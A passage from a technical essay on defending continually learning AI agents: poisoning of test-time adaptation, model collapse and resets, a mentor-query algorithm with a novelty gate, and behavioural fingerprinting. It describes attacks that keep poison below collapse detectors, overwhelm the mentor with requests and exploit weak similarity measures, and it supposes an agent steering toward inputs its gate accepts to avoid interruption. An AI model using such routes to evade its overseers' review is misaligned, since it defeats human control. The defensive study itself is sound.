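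Users' images also received almost the usual mix of labels, with a divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an older attack. But a defender might still have noticed something wrong by tracking the model's consistency on altered copies of an image. On a measure of how much that consistency changed, the attack scored 21 and the older attack 28.

Nguyen and Nguyen also tested CoTTA, which had held up well two years earlier. Their attack succeeded in only about 13 percent of cases at first, but in about 41 percent when they applied simple changes such as blurring, cropping and flipping to the attack images. They had not designed the attack specifically to defeat CoTTA's averaging, so an attacker who targeted it might do better.

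This attack requires the attacker's and victim's images to be in the same batch, so it would not work on an agent that handles one episode at a time. But if the agent learned from a poisoned episode, that episode could still change the network for later users.

### Decline without an attacker

Adaptation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the data. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adapting models on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another. On the easiest streams, the original model classified 34.1 percent of images correctly without adapting, while the adaptation method TENT averaged 3.9 percent. Each wrong prediction that TENT reinforced made further errors more likely. Models that fail this way end up assigning almost all inputs to a few classes.

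EATA, the best of the earlier methods, reached 48.2 percent on the same streams. But with a different network and harder streams, it scored 38.5 percent, compared with 42.0 percent for that network without adaptation. Press and colleagues got 49.3 percent on the easiest streams by resetting the model to its original state after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model only when its predictions became more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. They also reset only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output. On the hardest streams, the adaptation method ROID classified 12.5 percent of images correctly without resets, 15.4 percent with resets at fixed intervals and 22.2 percent with the authors' resets.

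A reset triggered by signs of collapse may work less well against an attacker. The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen hardly changed the mix of predicted labels, so it might never trigger a reset, while a fixed schedule would eventually remove the poison. Lim and colleagues, who tested accidental decline rather than attacks, also pull important parameters back towards their earlier values after a reset to preserve useful learning. This could restore some of the poison if the earlier values contained it.

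### Learning only from the mentor's answers

Most of the systems above determine on their own which data is safe to learn from. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent whose set of familiar inputs grows only when a mentor answers its request for help.

In each of $T$ rounds, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which can mean any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds without catastrophe minus its own:

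$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ is safe for input $x$ in round $t$, $m(x)$ is the mentor's action and $y_t$ is the agent's.

The algorithm has two parts. The first, an established method called Hedge, assigns a weight to each of many policies that the mentor might be following. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, lowers the weight of each policy that doesn't match the mentor's answer, and usually picks its next policy at random according to the weights.

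The second part is a novelty gate. Before taking the action that this policy proposes, the agent finds the most similar input in its familiar set for which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too far from the new one, the agent asks the mentor and adds the new input and the answer to the set. The set doesn't change when the agent acts without asking.

Suppose the mentor has approved an invoice for €100 and the threshold is €50. The agent will pay an invoice for €150 without asking, but it will not compare later invoices with that one. If the attacker next sends an invoice for €200, it is still €100 from the nearest approved one, so the agent asks. The attacker therefore needs the mentor's approval to continue the series of small steps that defeated the self-updating gate. The gate also takes the action into account, so the agent does not treat an invoice as familiar enough to pay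 just because it is close to one the mentor refused.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

An action the mentor takes for one input must be almost as safe for a similar input. If each euro of difference between two invoices adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, copying the mentor's action from an invoice that differs by €50 adds at most 0.005.

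Even with this assumption, in some cases the agent cannot become safe without constant help. Plaut and colleagues proved this by dividing the inputs into sections, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks so rarely that it has to guess in almost every section. With two possible actions, it guesses wrong in about 500,000 rounds. If each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

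The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. For some classes, it must also be impossible for an attacker to choose inputs exactly. Under these conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent's expected regret for inputs with $n$ features falls in proportion to

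$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}$$

and the number of requests grows no faster than

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero, but the share can fall very slowly. According to this bound, halving it takes 64 times as many rounds with one feature, 1,024 times as many with two, and over four trillion times as many with ten. FaceNet represents a face with 512 numbers, far too many for the bound to be of practical use. An agent might need fewer requests than the bound allows, but the result does not guarantee that.

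The agent is only guaranteed to become almost as safe as its mentor, who need not be perfect. If the mentor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a catastrophic mistake in each round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is only 37 percent, and an agent with no regret would do no better. A wrong answer also affects similar inputs. If the mentor approves a forged invoice for €300, the agent may pay similar invoices for €250 to €350 without asking. The analysis also assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, which a tired or deceived person may not do.

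A poor measure of likeness can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the gate compares invoices only by amount, and the mentor would pay a genuine €100 invoice but refuse a forged one. The distance between the two is zero, but copying the answer from one to the other is dangerous, so no value of $L$ satisfies the assumption. An attacker can then use mimicry as Wagner and Soto did. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does not require knowledge of how the features work, but the features must distinguish inputs that need different answers.

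### Where the comparison weakens

A network detector receives whatever traffic arrives, but an agent partly chooses its own data. Suppose an agent reads ten ordinary web pages and one written by an attacker. The attacker supplies 9 percent of what the agent reads, and the centroid ceiling is 0.1 radii. If the attacker's page then leads the agent to follow links to 49 more pages by the same attacker, the share rises to 83 percent and the ceiling to 5 radii.

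An agent's actions can also lead it into more dangerous situations. In the analysis by Plaut and colleagues, the agent and the mentor face the same series of inputs, so regret excludes the harm of reaching a situation the mentor would have avoided. They left open whether a similar guarantee is possible when some actions are irreversible and the agent gets only one attempt. An agent that had learned to avoid interruptions might steer towards inputs that its gate accepts.

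The centroid results assume that the distance between two inputs stays fixed, but in a neural network that keeps learning, it changes with the parameters. Two inputs that were far apart may become close even if the agent has added nothing to its familiar set. Features saved before an update are then no longer comparable with features computed after it. The defender has to keep the original inputs and reprocess them, or freeze the part of the network that produces the features.

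An agent that sorts a company's own archives may never receive a poisoned document, in which case a limit on outsiders' share would bring little benefit. The decline that Press and colleagues observed could still affect it, because unchecked learning can reinforce the agent's own mistakes. Resets and regular checks are therefore useful even where an attack is unlikely.

### Design rules and their cost in requests

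The safest rule is to let only the mentor's answers enlarge the familiar set. This matters most for a gate that measures distance from the nearest sample, since 40 percent of attackers in the face-recognition tests needed only one poison sample. In the invoice example, three approvals, at €200, €300 and €400, would cover everything from €150 to €450. If the agent had ten independent features, each with a range three times as wide as one approval covers, it would need at least $3^{10}$, or 59,049, approvals. The rule is practical only if the agent's work varies in a few important ways or falls into a small part of the possible range.

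If an agent has to learn from unchecked episodes, its gate should compare new inputs with an average of many samples, and the designer should limit how much of the data outsiders can supply. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 episodes a day, half of them from outsiders. To keep the outsiders' share of what it learns from within 10 percent, it can use only 55 of their 500 episodes. The mentor would have to check the other 445 before the agent could safely learn from them too. If the agent doesn't learn from them, it makes no extra requests at first, but new kinds of legitimate work from outsiders will stay unfamiliar for longer, and the agent will keep asking about them.

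The mentor should also review updates that repeatedly move the familiar set in one direction. At the error rate Lovisotto and colleagues measured for FaceNet, an agent that made 1,000 legitimate updates a day would send about 77 of them to the mentor. That number could rise to about 143 during a consistent but harmless change, such as a user starting to wear sunglasses.

An agent whose network keeps changing should reset to a frozen copy on a fixed schedule, and also when it shows signs of decline. It should store the mentor's answers separately, so that a reset removes only learning the mentor hasn't checked. If that learning had made 5 percent of the agent's work familiar, a reset would cause about 50 extra requests for help per 1,000 episodes until the agent relearned it.

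Between resets, the defender can compare the agent's behaviour with a fixed reference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentProv* to check whether a company selling access to an AI model was running the model it advertised. They gave models 20 kinds of task with several equivalent tools, recorded 50 choices for each, and compared the pattern of choices with that of a trusted copy. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When the same model ran under added instructions from the provider, the test wrongly reported a different model in 7 percent of cases.

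An agent's choice of tools is therefore stable enough to serve as a reference. The mentor doesn't have to help with the comparison until it finds a difference. Legitimate learning can also change which tools an agent prefers, so someone then has to find out what caused the change. A fixed set of questions would probably miss poisoning that affects only inputs with a particular mark.

A gate that measures only how closely an input resembles past inputs cannot stop an attack that looks familiar, so the agent should also ask about some familiar inputs chosen at random. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm includes such checks. With one feature and a million rounds, the agent asks in 10 percent of rounds under their formula, whatever the input looks like. If an attacker sends six forged invoices, checking 10 percent gives a 47 percent chance of examining at least one of them and requires 100 requests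 per 1,000 episodes. Checking 1 percent requires only ten requests but reduces the chance to 6 percent.

Random checks will often come too late for actions that nobody can undo, so the agent should ask before every such action, however familiar the input looks. If 2 percent of its episodes involve one, the agent will make 20 of these requests per 1,000 episodes, and that number will not fall as it gains experience.

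An attacker can add to this burden by sending odd but harmless inputs until the mentor has no time to answer carefully. Limiting how many requests for help each sender can trigger protects the mentor's time, but it is safe only if the agent doesn't act on unfamiliar inputs over the limit. If it handled them without asking, an attacker could avoid the mentor's review by sending enough inputs to exceed the limit.
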